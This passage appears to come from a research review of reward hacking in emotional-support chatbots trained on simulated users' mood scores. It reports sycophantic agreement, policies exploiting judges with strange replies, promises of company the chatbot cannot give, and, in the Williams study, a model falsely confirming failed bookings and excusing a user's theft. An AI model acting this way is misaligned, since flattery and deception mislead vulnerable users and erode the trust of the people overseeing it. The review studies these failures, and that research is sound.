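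For one of their tests, the team collected 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. In every case the readers had sided with the author. GPT-4o then retold each story from the point of view of the person at fault. If $s(p_i)$ is 1 when a chatbot clears the author of the original post $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $s(p'_i)$ is the same for the retold version, the score is

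$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(p_i)\,s(p'_i),$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs. A chatbot adds to the score only by clearing both sides. On average, the eleven models did so in 48% of cases. A person telling their own story may leave out damaging details, and so may GPT-4o, so some of these double acquittals could be fair answers to two different accounts. Still, this is what a policy would do if it had learned to please both Tom and Priya, and these models did it without any training on mood scores.

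Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' replies with human replies to 3,027 requests for advice. The models validated the user's emotions or perspective in 72% of cases, against 22% for people, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 88%, against 60%. The difference in validation is harder to interpret, because the measure counts reassurance whether or not it is appropriate. Many people who write to a support chatbot want some warmth, so a terse answer from a stranger online is not clearly the right standard for comparison.

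### Scoring warmth and agreement separately

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this problem directly, using 50 pairs of replies that a language model wrote to requests from ELEPHANT. Both replies in a pair had the same warm opening sentence and the same reasoning, but one reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other simply endorsed the user. ELEPHANT's validation measure flagged all of the sound replies and 96% of the flattering ones. Its framing measure separated them much better, flagging 10% of the sound replies and 88% of the flattering ones, but it also flagged most sound replies when the team varied their style. The test did not cover ELEPHANT's comparison of opposite perspectives, which avoids this problem because it depends on the verdict.

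FIGS, short for Factual Integrity and Grounded Support, scores sycophancy and validation on separate scales. In its running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline deliberately and asks for help with a complaint. The seven sycophancy rules test whether the chatbot's judgements follow the evidence. Under one rule, if the chatbot has said that the missed deadline does not prove intent, it should keep to that view when the user writes "I need you to take my side" without adding facts. Under another, it should change that view if the user produces a verified message in which the colleague admits to holding back work. The three validation rules test whether the chatbot acknowledges what the user has shared, represents it accurately and leaves decisions to the user.

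Pulipaka and colleagues built 500 scenarios, 390 for sycophancy and 110 for validation. In each one, a simulated user sends five messages, adapting them to the chatbot's replies. A separate language model, the judge, then scores the whole conversation. The judge agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with one another. With an ordinary prompt, eight leading models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. Giving way to pressure was the most common failure, and 94% of the failures that the judge cited came after the first reply. Seven of the eight models failed no more than 5.5% of the validation scenarios. The team built each scenario twice and preferred versions that a trial model had failed, so these rates do not describe everyday use.

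When prompted to put accuracy first, the models became much less sycophantic, but many of their replies became cold. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on the sycophancy scenarios fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its validation failures rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. With a third prompt, written to elicit both firm judgement and proportionate warmth, Gemini failed 24.9% of the sycophancy scenarios, and its validation failures did not rise above their original level. The team had tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but the result shows that a model can become considerably more candid without becoming colder.

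The hidden intentions of RLVER's simulated users lead them to reward behaviour on both of these scales. The 127 users who want empathy or a listener reward much of what FIGS calls validation. The 66 who want to hear that they are not at fault also reward a chatbot for giving in when they press it to take their side, which FIGS counts as a failure. A policy trained on all of them might therefore do well on validation and badly on sycophancy, and a single mood score would not show the difference. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against training on the FIGS judge, since a policy could learn to satisfy the judge without behaving better. That advice would rule out adding the judge to the reward as a penalty on agreement.

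### Where the tendency to agree comes from

Some of this tendency may predate the mood reward. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. On measures taken from ELEPHANT, the models scored between 41.2% and 52.9% after learning to predict text, and between 74.5% and 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The next stage, preference alignment, trains a model on pairs of replies in which one is marked as better. Across three benchmarks, this stage raised the scores in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, although many researchers have blamed it for sycophancy.

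The Qwen model that Wang and colleagues trained had also learned to follow instructions beforehand. It may already have tended to side with users, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. To find out how much the mood reward added to this tendency, a developer would need to run the same sycophancy test on Qwen before and after RLVER training.

Human preferences seem to favour warm replies. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of ELEPHANT, examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

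Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked more closely at whether the agreement was appropriate. In three datasets, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than it was less agreeable, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The margin was often largest where the user was right. However, false claims about moral or interpersonal matters produced a margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from users of an open website. For the same kind of claim, the margin was −2.3 points in a dataset designed to capture diverse values. People's preferences can therefore reward unwarranted agreement in the kind of conversation that emotional-support chatbots have, but this depends on who is judging and what they are asked to judge.

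The same team found a mechanism closer to RLVER's when they replaced human preferences with scoring rules written by a language model. They searched 3,602 values for those most likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, and selected 20, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote a set of rules for rewarding each value. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the rules for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views and penalised replies that challenged them. A second set of rules for each value rewarded its opposite.

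Bhattacharjee and colleagues then used GRPO to train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each set. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew steadily from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000, and all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. For supportiveness, the gap was 5.98 points.

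RLVER's reaction rules are similar in that a language model writes them and the simulator applies them as it scores each reply. The rules for supportiveness rewarded agreement as a side effect, whereas the "not at fault" scripts explicitly call for it. This makes it more plausible that RLVER's training increases unwarranted agreement, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose their values to show the effect, and when they drew 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. Rewarding the opposite of empathy did not reduce inappropriate agreement below the level seen with a neutral judge, although rewarding the opposite of each of the other 19 values did. Making a chatbot less empathetic may therefore be a poor way to make it more honest.

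## Simulated users that are easier to please than people

A policy can also earn high mood scores because its simulated users are more forgiving than people in distress would be. If a simulated user has no reason to object, a vague "you've got this" or an offer that no chatbot can fulfill may be enough to get a high score, even without flattery or taking sides.

### A standard user and a harder one

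Wang and colleagues built a harder version of their simulated user and trained policies with each version. The standard user's mood may rise in response to general encouragement, but the harder user's mood rises only when a reply explicitly addresses its hidden intention. The harder user's instructions also strictly forbid it to reveal that intention, so it offers more details from its persona and background instead.

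To measure the difference, the team gave both users the same conversations from the SAGE benchmark, each ending in a typical example of one supportive strategy, such as praise or advice. The team counted a strategy as accepted if the user's mood rose. The standard user accepted 52.4% of strategies and the harder one 33.1%. The harder user also expressed less of what it thought and needed, with a rating of 63.6% compared with 78.6% for the standard user.

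Wang and colleagues did not test the same replies on people, so these rates do not show which simulated user is more realistic. The standard user's mood failed to rise after almost half of the replies, so it is not very easy to please. But even a small rise adds to the reward. If a generic line of encouragement raises the mood by two points, eight of them raise it from 40 to 56, and the policy can earn that reward without learning what the user wants.

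Some of the trained models behaved in roughly this way. According to Wang and colleagues, models trained without private reasoning tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you" and "You're not alone". They do not report how much these replies raised the simulated user's mood score.

The next table gives the average final mood for policies trained with each user, all using PPO.

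| User in training | Format | Score with standard user | Score with harder user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Direct reply | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Standard | Think-then-say | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Harder | Direct reply | 19.8 | 25.9 |
| Harder | Think-then-say | 66.4 | 44.7 |

Policies trained with the standard user did better on both tests, even the harder one, than policies trained with the harder user. Private reasoning weakened this effect. Without it, training with the harder user raised the score on the standard test only to 19.8, from 13.3 for the untrained model.

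Wang and colleagues suggest that a strict, reserved user gives too little feedback while a weak policy is still exploring. As a rough calculation, suppose the user's mood starts at 40, each accepted reply adds five points, and every other reply subtracts five. After eight turns, the mood would average about 42 if 52.4% of replies were accepted, and about 26 if 33.1% were. The untrained Qwen model did worse than this even with standard users, most of whom it drove away. If nearly every conversation with the harder user ends close to zero, the algorithm has few successes to reinforce.

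Training with the harder user also made the think-then-say policy better at recognising feelings and unspoken needs but worse at making practical suggestions. Wang and colleagues think that most of its practice conversations never reached a point where advice would have been welcome.

The harder user was both stricter and more reserved, so the experiment cannot show which trait caused the worse results. It also does not show that training with a forgiving user leads to better support for real people, because simulated users produced all the test scores. The best policy's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6 on the harder test, perhaps because part of its success depended on users who were easy to please, or perhaps only because a stricter user gives lower scores. The untrained model's score on the harder test would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

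### Help-seekers who cooperate

The harder user's prompt makes it strict, but not necessarily realistic. Studies of other simulators have more directly compared simulated help-seekers with people, and the most common criticism is that the simulated ones cooperate too readily.

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), twelve trained volunteers supported a distressed client played by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then reviewed recordings of the sessions. One called the client "too perfect", and another found it "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. They said real clients would dwell on their feelings or resist suggestions rather than become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. In one session, the client asked outright for help and accepted the first suggestion with little resistance.

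One of the professionals also thought that a volunteer might have mistaken the client's agreement for real progress, when the client might only have been trying to please. People can learn to notice this, but training on mood scores doesn't teach a policy to do so, because a simulated user who agrees and cheers up produces the same reward whether or not a real person would have.

Heo, Jin and Jo (2026), in *Stress-Testing Emotional Support Models*, tested how support chatbots perform when the simulated help-seeker is less cooperative. They collected 11,066 conversations from Reddit support groups, keeping the blunt and aggressive messages that other datasets tend to filter out, and trained a simulator on 8,868 of them. They then tested seven chatbots with this simulator and with several earlier, more cooperative ones. The chatbots all scored high on support skills with the earlier simulators,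 but their scores dropped sharply and their ranking changed with the Reddit-based one.

An automated judge might give lower scores simply because the help-seeker sounds unhappy, so Heo and colleagues asked two graduate students in clinical psychology to rate 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5. The students' average ratings were lower than for conversations in which a prompted GPT-4o played the help-seeker, by 0.90 points for comforting, 1.58 for suggestions and 1.92 for informativeness. These drops were larger than the automated judge's, so the judge had not exaggerated them. The chatbots kept apologising when help-seekers resisted, and kept asking similar questions when help-seekers said little.

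In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, eight counsellors played difficult clients based on cases from their own practice instead of online posts. Each talked to three of eight Chinese support systems, giving minimal answers, avoiding the central issue or challenging attempts to help. In interviews afterwards, they complained of repetitive validation and stock phrases, and said that some systems sided with the client so strongly that they could reinforce a one-sided view of events.

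The researchers used these sessions to design a simulated difficult seeker and tested 17 systems with it. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its rating for improving the seeker's mood was about 1.5 out of 5, compared with 4.9 when the simulator received only the person's profile and situation. Its engagement rating fell from 4.9 to 1.8. Part of this fall is built into the simulator, because at each turn the program has a 30% chance of forcing the seeker into a more negative state, whatever the chatbot has said. Mood ratings therefore depend strongly on which simulator plays the user, and these figures don't estimate how badly GPT-5.4 would do with real clients.

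The same study found that conversations with difficult seekers can be useful for training, which seems to conflict with the RLVER result. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on conversations in which GPT-5.4 supported easy seekers, difficult seekers or both. Training on both worked best, raising the small model's engagement rating with difficult seekers from 1.18 to 1.68. However, the small model was imitating GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, so it did not have to discover good replies by itself. That fits Wang and colleagues' explanation that their policy had too few successes to learn from.

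None of these studies tested RLVER's simulated users, some of whom are angry or suspicious by design and all of whom can leave the conversation. The nearest evidence about the underlying model comes from a study of customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. DeepSeek-V3.1, a later version of the model that RLVER used, resembled people most closely, with a score of 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

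The simulators as a group were still too easy on the service agent. They were more cooperative than people and gave more positive feedback. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people pushed back. GPT-5.1, for example, overrated the agent's overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. If DeepSeek-V3 has the same tendency when it plays someone in distress, a clumsy reply from an RLVER policy would lower the mood score less than it should. Zhou and colleagues did not study emotional support, so this is only a plausible weakness.

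These comparisons concern testing, but a similar problem can arise in training. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small general-purpose assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model that had only been prompted to play a user. The rewards of the assistant trained with it rose during training, but in a study with 283 participants it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from chance. An assistant trained with a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages won 58.1%.

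Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to the role-playing model's predictable behaviour, which left the assistant unprepared for people who rephrase confusingly, skip steps or get frustrated. The assistant did learn something, since it won 55.4% of comparisons with the untrained one on a benchmark of real requests. Its reward came from separate judges who rated the quality of its replies, not from a mood score. The study is still relevant here because the reward rose in simulation with no detectable benefit to the people who used the trained assistant.

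### One model as both user and scorer

DeepSeek-V3 both plays RLVER's simulated user and scores the replies. In *Echo-N1*, a report on a companion chatbot from the company NatureSelect, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that combining these roles makes SAGE vulnerable to collusion. Their own test system separates them.

The policy and the simulator are different models and can "collude" without agreeing on anything. A single misjudgement by the simulator can affect both the score and the rest of the conversation. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly judges that "everything will be fine" comforts the man who is worried about his father's biopsy, it raises his mood score and then writes a grateful reply. On the next turn, it uses that reply and the higher score as part of the evidence about how he feels. A real man might have answered coldly, which would have shown that the reassurance had failed.

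Since the simulator's analysis of each reply shapes its next message as well as the score, the policy can learn which phrases in a message indicate a high score and which indicate that a different kind of reply would score better. This is much like learning to read people if the simulator models them accurately, but if it misjudges them in consistent ways, the policy learns cues that reflect those errors.

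No one has documented this exploit in RLVER. A developer could look for it by having people write the user's next message at selected points and checking whether the conversation still went well. One result suggests that the gains do not come only from the joint role. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate their policies on five abilities, such as insight and practical suggestions, and told it to concentrate on the policy's replies, not the user's messages. All four policies trained with the standard user did better than the untrained model. But the judging model may favor some of the same kinds of replies as the simulator, so this is only limited reassurance.

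Using separate models to simulate the user and judge the replies would not be enough to prevent exploitation. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained a policy to sound more human, they first used a general-purpose language model as the judge. The policy exploited the judge with strange replies, and the reward kept rising. That judge was not simulating the user, although it scored human-likeness rather than mood. In emotional support, the simulated user's thanks could also mislead a separate judge, because the judge would read them as part of the conversation.

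### Meals, memories and promises

RLVER's prompt describes the conversation to the policy as a chat with a friend and doesn't identify the policy as a chatbot. The simulator's prompts call the policy an "NPC" (non-player character), a term for a game character that no player controls. The simulation doesn't specify whether this friend has a body, a past or free time, so the simulated user has no grounds to doubt the policy's claims about itself.

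In Wang and colleagues' published conversations about an employee's dismissed idea, for example, the policy trained without private reasoning first suggests that it and the employee "grab a bite later". The employee is unimpressed and asks for more than a listener. The policy then offers to go over the idea with the employee that night, and the employee thanks it. Two replies later, the policy promises to be there when the employee presents, "clapping the loudest", and the employee says this kind of support means a lot.

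A chatbot could help with a document that evening if the person came back and pasted it in, but it cannot eat a meal or applaud in a meeting room. Many people would take these offers as friendly figures of speech, but a lonely person may find it painful to be offered company that does not exist. The simulated user never has this experience, because it never reaches dinner time or the day of the presentation.

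The policy trained with private reasoning makes promises that are harder to classify. It tells the employee "I am with you all the way" and later says it will be there when they are ready. A chatbot may well be available whenever someone opens the app, but it may not remember them, and the company could change or withdraw it. One volunteer in Sim and colleagues' study was wary of such reassurance early in a conversation because it might lead the person to depend on the supporter.

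The conversations contain these offers and promises but do not establish that they are exploits. Wang and colleagues do not publish the mood scores alongside the replies, and each reply contains other kinds of support that may have pleased the simulated user. The untrained model might also have offered a meal when told to act as a friend. Scoring the same replies with and without the impossible offer would show whether the offer raises the mood score.

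It is also unclear how often the policies made such claims. The labelling instructions include a category for unconditional companionship, with "I will always be by your side to support you" among the examples, but none of the five groups in the published curves includes it. The curves count personal stories only as part of deep empathy. The two published conversations contain no invented memories, so the trained policies could plausibly use that exploit but have not been shown to.

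A supporter can be warm without making such claims. In another example from the labelling instructions, the supporter wishes they could "pass through the screen" to make the person some hot soup. This expresses the same affection as the dinner invitation but admits that the supporter cannot come. A simulated user may well score the two alike, in which case the reward does not favour the honest version.

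### Nothing after the last turn

RLVER limits conversations to eight or ten turns, or about 16 to 20 messages, and does not simulate the person after the last turn. In Sim and colleagues' study, the volunteers exchanged an average of 34 messages with the simulated client over half an hour, and the professionals still thought that some volunteers had moved towards a conclusion too soon.

The policy can therefore make predictions that nothing will test. In the conversation about the dismissed idea, it tells the employee to pitch it again with a sharper angle and predicts "a way better response". If the boss was right that the idea lacked depth, a second pitch could go as badly as the first. But the employee feels better at the end of the conversation, and the policy receives its reward before the next meeting.

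The same calculation applies to more serious decisions. Suppose a simulated user is furious with her manager and wants to resign tonight. One reply applauds her courage and raises her mood by eight points. Another says that her anger makes sense but asks how long her savings would last, and raises her mood by one point. If the rest of the conversation goes equally well, the first reply gets 0.07 more reward. A real woman who resigned might be unable to pay her rent two months later, but the reward is never corrected to reflect that.

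Some kinds of comfort also help only briefly. One volunteer in Sim and colleagues' study tried to distract the client by talking about leaves turning yellow. The professionals accepted that distraction can bring temporary relief, but warned that it may suppress feelings the person needs to work through. A mood score taken a few turns later would reflect the relief but not any later effects of suppressing those feelings.

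Each RLVER training conversation starts with a new character, so the policy never encounters a user who has come back every night for a month and stopped calling friends, and it isn't penalized for replies that encourage this kind of dependence. But it isn't rewarded for return visits either, and it gains nothing by prolonging a conversation, since a simulated user whose mood reaches 100 may say goodbye. Training could therefore encourage dependence only indirectly, by rewarding replies that please people in the moment and also make them rely on the chatbot. This is plausible, given that people in the earlier experiments were more willing to return to a sycophantic model, but nobody has followed users of an RLVER-trained policy to find out.

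A more realistic simulated user would not solve this problem if the simulation still ended with the conversation. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit-based simulator covers only single conversations, whereas the effects of emotional support often build up over many. Their evaluation does not measure lasting recovery, well-being or changes in behaviour.

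## Drift in the style of replies

Because every RLVER conversation starts with a new character, the reward also cannot detect when the policy repeats the same phrases across conversations. A reply can suit its own conversation and still use a phrase that would irritate anyone who read it in fifty replies. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) includes sample replies from a small Qwen model that the team trained with a reward for good counselling. The model opened its replies to someone burnt out after a promotion, someone considering therapy and someone who had just lost their job with "It sounds like you're carrying a lot". This suits the first and third person, but the person considering therapy had just thanked the supporter and said they felt comforted. Before training, the same model had opened its three replies in three different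 ways.

A reward for a whole conversation encourages such habits because it does not separate what helped from what merely happened to be there. A high score tends to reinforce all the wording in the conversation, including the opening phrases, the dashes and the slang. If the simulator slightly prefers one of these, the effect can build up over many updates. Suppose a policy opens 1% of its replies with a certain phrase, and each training step raises the odds of that opening by 2%. After 350 steps, the odds have grown by a factor of

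$$1.02^{350} \approx 1{,}023,$$

and the phrase opens 91% of replies, although no single step made a noticeable difference. Real updates are noisier and less regular than this.

Some of a policy's style also comes from its instructions. RLVER's plain format specifies brief replies with everyday words, interjections and flexible grammar, whereas the think-then-say format specifies only a warm, natural and casual tone. In the published conversations about the employee's dismissed idea, the replies from the policy trained without private reasoning include "Oof" and an offer to be the employee's "hype guy", while those from the policy trained with reasoning have longer and more solemn paragraphs. The different prompts could account for much of this contrast.

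The second policy's replies have their own repeated patterns. Each of the first three tells the employee in some form that they are not alone, and three of the four use the same kind of contrast, as in "it is not just unfair—it is a loss for everyone". Wang and colleagues do not publish the untrained model's replies to this employee, so these patterns may have been present before training.

### From solutions to empathy

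Wang and colleagues tracked the style of their four policies' replies on two axes from SAGE. The first runs from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), and the second runs from −5 (structured) to +5 (creative).

A language model places each policy on the map in three stages. It first explains why the simulated user's mood did or did not improve in each conversation, and condenses these explanations into a profile of the policy's personality, professional role and social distance from users. It then works out how often the policy uses each kind of support, such as praise or advice. Finally, it uses the profile and these percentages to choose the policy's coordinates.

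The untrained model started near (−4.50, −3.33). The paper names the empathy axis first, so −4.50 is probably the model's position on that axis, though the placement prompt lists the axes in the opposite order. In either order, its replies were formulaic and strongly focused on solutions. All four policies then moved sharply towards empathy, and the two trained with reasoning reached +4.08 with PPO and +3.92 with GRPO.

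The policies moved less on the axis that measures how structured their replies are. Only the PPO policy with reasoning clearly left the structured half, reaching +0.83 by step 350. Wang and colleagues describe this as a change from bullet points to free-form "narrative coaching". The GRPO policy with reasoning just crossed the midpoint, at +0.17. The two policies without reasoning stayed in the structured half, even though their prompt asked for casual language. The placement prompt defines "structured" as formulaic or routine, so a casual reply can still count as structured.

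The coordinates are a language model's judgments, and the paper reports no human check on them. The placement prompt specifies a range from −1 to 1, but the results run from −5 to +5, and the paper doesn't explain why. The profile also starts from explanations of why the user's mood rose, so a policy that pleases the simulator may look more empathetic partly because it succeeded. Still, a shift of about eight points on a ten-point scale is hard to attribute to these problems alone, and it agrees with the growth in praise and empathy found in the strategy labels.

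Whether the shift is an improvement depends on the person. If a man's dog has just died, a question about the dog is probably better than five tips for coping with grief. But if a woman has until Friday to dispute her landlord's decision to keep her deposit, a warm reply that never mentions the deadline fails her, even if she feels better for a day or two. Of RLVER's 500 training users, 184 want advice, a critical analysis of the problem or an explanation of other people's behaviour. A policy that treated them all like people who want to be heard would serve many of them badly. The map can't show whether this happens, because it gives one average position for all users and puts solutions and empathy at opposite ends, as if more of one meant less of the other.

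The untrained model's style probably needed to change, because ordinary chatbots tend to give too much advice and ask too few questions. Zhan and colleagues examined real support conversations with three older chatbots and found advice in 64% to 89% of replies, depending on the chatbot. Questions appeared in only 25% to 34%, compared with 42% for human supporters.

It is harder to tell whether the trained policies shifted too far away from solutions. All four earned higher ratings than the untrained model for practical suggestions, so their advice may have improved even as they focused less on solutions. But under the scoring guide for suggestions, a policy can also earn top marks by gracefully returning to companionship when advice is not needed, so a high rating does not always mean that the user received practical help.

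### Longer replies

Wang and colleagues investigated whether writing more served as a shortcut to higher mood scores. Using 30 test scenarios, they plotted mood scures during training alongside the number of tokens (words and word fragments) generated. The PPO policy with reasoning at first wrote less than the one without, and its output grew only after its mood scores had become higher than the other's. The GRPO policy with reasoning wrote less than its counterpart for most of the training. The team concludes that these curves refute the idea that verbosity was a shortcut.

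The early gains came before the output grew, which counts against length as their cause. This order does not explain the later growth, and comparing two trained policies cannot show whether adding words raised either one's score. It is also unclear what the curves count. If they show totals per conversation, they would rise as fewer users left early, even if the replies stayed the same length. If they include the private reasoning, changes there could hide changes in the replies. The extra terms in the training objective were also meant to help control verbosity, so modest growth would not show that length has no effect on the simulator's scores.

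Length has been a problem with other rewards. When Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained their companion chatbot, Echo-N1, they tried a reward model called WorldPM, which gives each reply a single number. After fine-tuning, WorldPM picked the better of two replies in 98% of test pairs. But within a few steps of reinforcement learning, the chatbot's replies grew to the maximum length allowed. The better replies in the reward model's training data were usually longer, and the team thinks the model learned to favour length regardless of content.

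A token count also misses changes in tone, format and vocabulary. In a prompt for evaluating finished conversations, Zhang, Sun and colleagues penalise strained metaphors, language that sounds like a radio drama, and replies that restate the user's feelings in fancier words without adding anything. A simulated user might reward any of these faults, and they could become more common without making replies longer. These exploits are plausible in RLVER, but nobody has tested for them. One test would be to rewrite the policy's replies in plain words, keep the content the same, and compare the changes in mood.

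### Replies that sound human

The clearest documented style exploit in companion training occurred with Echo-N1. Zhang, Sun and colleagues first used a general-purpose language model as the judge, and it rewarded strange replies. It scored human-likeness, not mood, giving a reply 1 if the reply seemed more likely to come from a person than from a model, and 0 otherwise.

A translated example in the paper's appendix is a speech that dismisses "secular morality" as a shackle, tells the reader that they are free, brave and loved, and ends "you, my friend, you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini 2.5 Pro classified it as human with 95% confidence, although the judging prompt had named fragmented sentences and exaggerated emotion as possible signs of a machine. Gemini's explanation attributed the repetition and fragments to a person overcome by feeling and cited the imperfection as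 proof of authenticity. This is a warning for RLVER too, because it shows that a judge can produce a fluent, readable justification for a bad score.

The team collected these strange replies as a test of hard cases. Gemini recognised 12.5% of them as machine-written, GPT-5 28.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 32.3%. The rates are low partly because the team chose replies that had already fooled a judge, but none of the three models exceeded 51% on the ordinary test set either.

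Zhang, Sun and colleagues then trained two judges of their own. The context-free judge reads only the reply, while the context-aware judge also reads the conversation before it. To train the context-aware judge, they took dialogues between people and replaced the last reply in some of them with one from a model. They also swapped the last user message between two dialogues and left the replies in place. Suppose one user writes that an interview went badly and receives the reply "Oh no, what did they ask?", while another writes about adopting a kitten and receives the reply "Send me a photo!" After the swap, both replies still sound human, but each answers the wrong message. To notice the problem, a judge has to check how the messages fit together.

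On the hard cases, the context-free judge was right 90.6% of the time and the context-aware judge only 31.3%. But in reinforcement learning, the context-free judge led to severe reward hacking, as the policy learned natural-sounding phrases that ignored the logic of the conversation. The team found only the context-aware judge usable. Accuracy on a fixed set of old exploits therefore poorly predicted how well a judge would withstand a policy that was still finding new ones.

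An exploit this crude is less likely with mood scores. RLVER's simulated user scores each reply in context, so a speech about secular morality would probably lower the score. Echo-N1's policy also wrote only one reply to a fixed conversation, so it never had to respond to a confused user. Emotionally intense language that stays on topic would be harder for RLVER's simulator to detect.

### The same moves again and again

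Replies can also become uniform in the tactics they use. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of empathic replies into ten tactics, such as validation, paraphrasing and advice. A single template that arranges these tactics in a structured sequence matched 83% to 90% of replies from language models, and 60% to 83% in a separate sample. Human replies varied more. People tend to rate the models' replies as more empathic than human ones, and the team suggests that the template is why. If so, a reward based on how a reply feels to the user gives a policy no incentive to abandon the template.

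Zhan and colleagues extended this work from single replies to whole conversations. They define the "stickiness" of a tactic $T$ as the probability that it appears in one reply given that it appeared in the one before:

$$P(T \in \text{turn}_t \mid T \in \text{turn}_{t-1}).$$

Repetition of tactics averaged between 0.50 and 0.56 for GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and 0.27 for human supporters. Chatbots write longer replies with room for more tactics, which makes repetition more likely by chance. But the chatbots were much more likely to use a tactic if their previous reply had contained it, whereas this made little difference for people. Newer models may behave differently.

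The evidence that users mind repeated tactics is weak. In 69 conversations, people were somewhat less willing to use a chatbot again if it repeated its tactics more (a correlation of −0.29). The team tested eight such correlations, and this one would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for that number of tests.

Zhan and colleagues also trained two small Qwen models with GRPO, using different rewards. The table shows the results for the larger model. A language model gave the empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, and it agreed with experts about as closely as the experts agreed with one another.

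| Source of the replies | Words per reply | Tactics per reply | Stickiness | Empathy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 20.6 | 1.97 | 0.27 | 2.90 |
| Untrained model | 75.0 | 4.65 | 0.57 | 3.75 |
| Trained for quality | 205.0 | 6.58 | 0.67 | 4.62 |
| Trained for quality and novelty | 169.6 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 4.67 |
| Trained for quality and breadth | 196.9 | 8.83 | 0.86 | 3.49 |

The quality reward came from a model trained on preferences between counselling replies. Training with this reward made the policy's replies almost three times as long and more repetitive, despite a penalty on replies over 200 tokens, while the empathy rating rose. Because the reward scored single replies, this result is not direct evidence that mood scores cause the same drift, but it makes that drift more plausible.

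The novelty reward compares the mix of tactics in the current reply, $Q_t$, with the mix in the previous one, $P_{t-1}$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q_t \,\|\, P_{t-1}) = \sum_{k=1}^{10} Q_t(k) \log \frac{Q_t(k)}{P_{t-1}(k)}.$$

This measure is zero when the two mixes are identical and grows as they diverge, up to a cap of 5. Adding it to the quality reward made the larger model less repetitive than it had been before training. The smaller model only returned to its original stickiness of 0.51.

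The breadth reward, which favours using many tactics in one reply, also led to an exploit. The larger model used almost nine of the ten tactics in each reply, and its rating for shifting the focus to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23 out of 5.

Each model in these tests continued a conversation that a human supporter had conducted up to that point, so the tests do not show whether the novelty reward would keep a chatbot varied once its own replies made up the history. A model may also change tactics without changing its wording. The larger model trained for quality and novelty still opened all three of its published sample replies with "It sounds like you're".

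## Treating susceptible users differently

An exploit that a policy uses with only one user in fifty is harder to find than a phrase that opens most of its conversations, because the other 49 conversations look normal. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced such an exploit by training models on simulated users' approval. Companies were becoming interested in training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings from the public, and the team wanted to know what chatbots might learn from this. The models are small and old by current standards, but the study remains the best-known demonstration that such training can produce harmful support.

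### Training on users' ratings

The team built four settings. In booking-assistance, the booking tool always fails and the user cannot see the error message. In political-questions, users prefer answers that match their ideology. In action-advice, users ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The setting closest to emotional support is therapy-talk, where users tell a therapy app about an existing problem such as gambling, drinking or overspending.

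A therapy-talk conversation consists of one message and one reply. The policy also receives notes on the user, which list their history, habits of thought and character traits. After the reply, a language model estimates how the user would rate it from 1 to 10. The rating prompt specifies what the user wants. In the overspending scenarios, for example, some users want the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and others want it to tell them not to. If $p(k)$ is the probability that the language model assigns to rating $k$, the reward is

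$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k),$$

so a reply with an even chance of a 6 or a 9 earns 7.5.

Williams and colleagues trained the model with repeated rounds of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an algorithm that learns from separate examples of good and bad replies. In a typical round, they sampled 160 conversations, used the ten with the highest ratings as good examples and the ten with the lowest as bad ones, and updated the model before sampling again.

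The main policy started as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose safety training had made its replies almost entirely harmless. When every user rewarded harmful replies, it produced more of them within a few rounds. In booking-assistance, the policy claimed that failed bookings had gone through. In therapy-talk, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards asked about selling medication from work to pay for more gambling, and the policy described the theft as "more like a temporary loan". Harmful behaviour also increased in three sizes of Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

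### Learning whom to encourage

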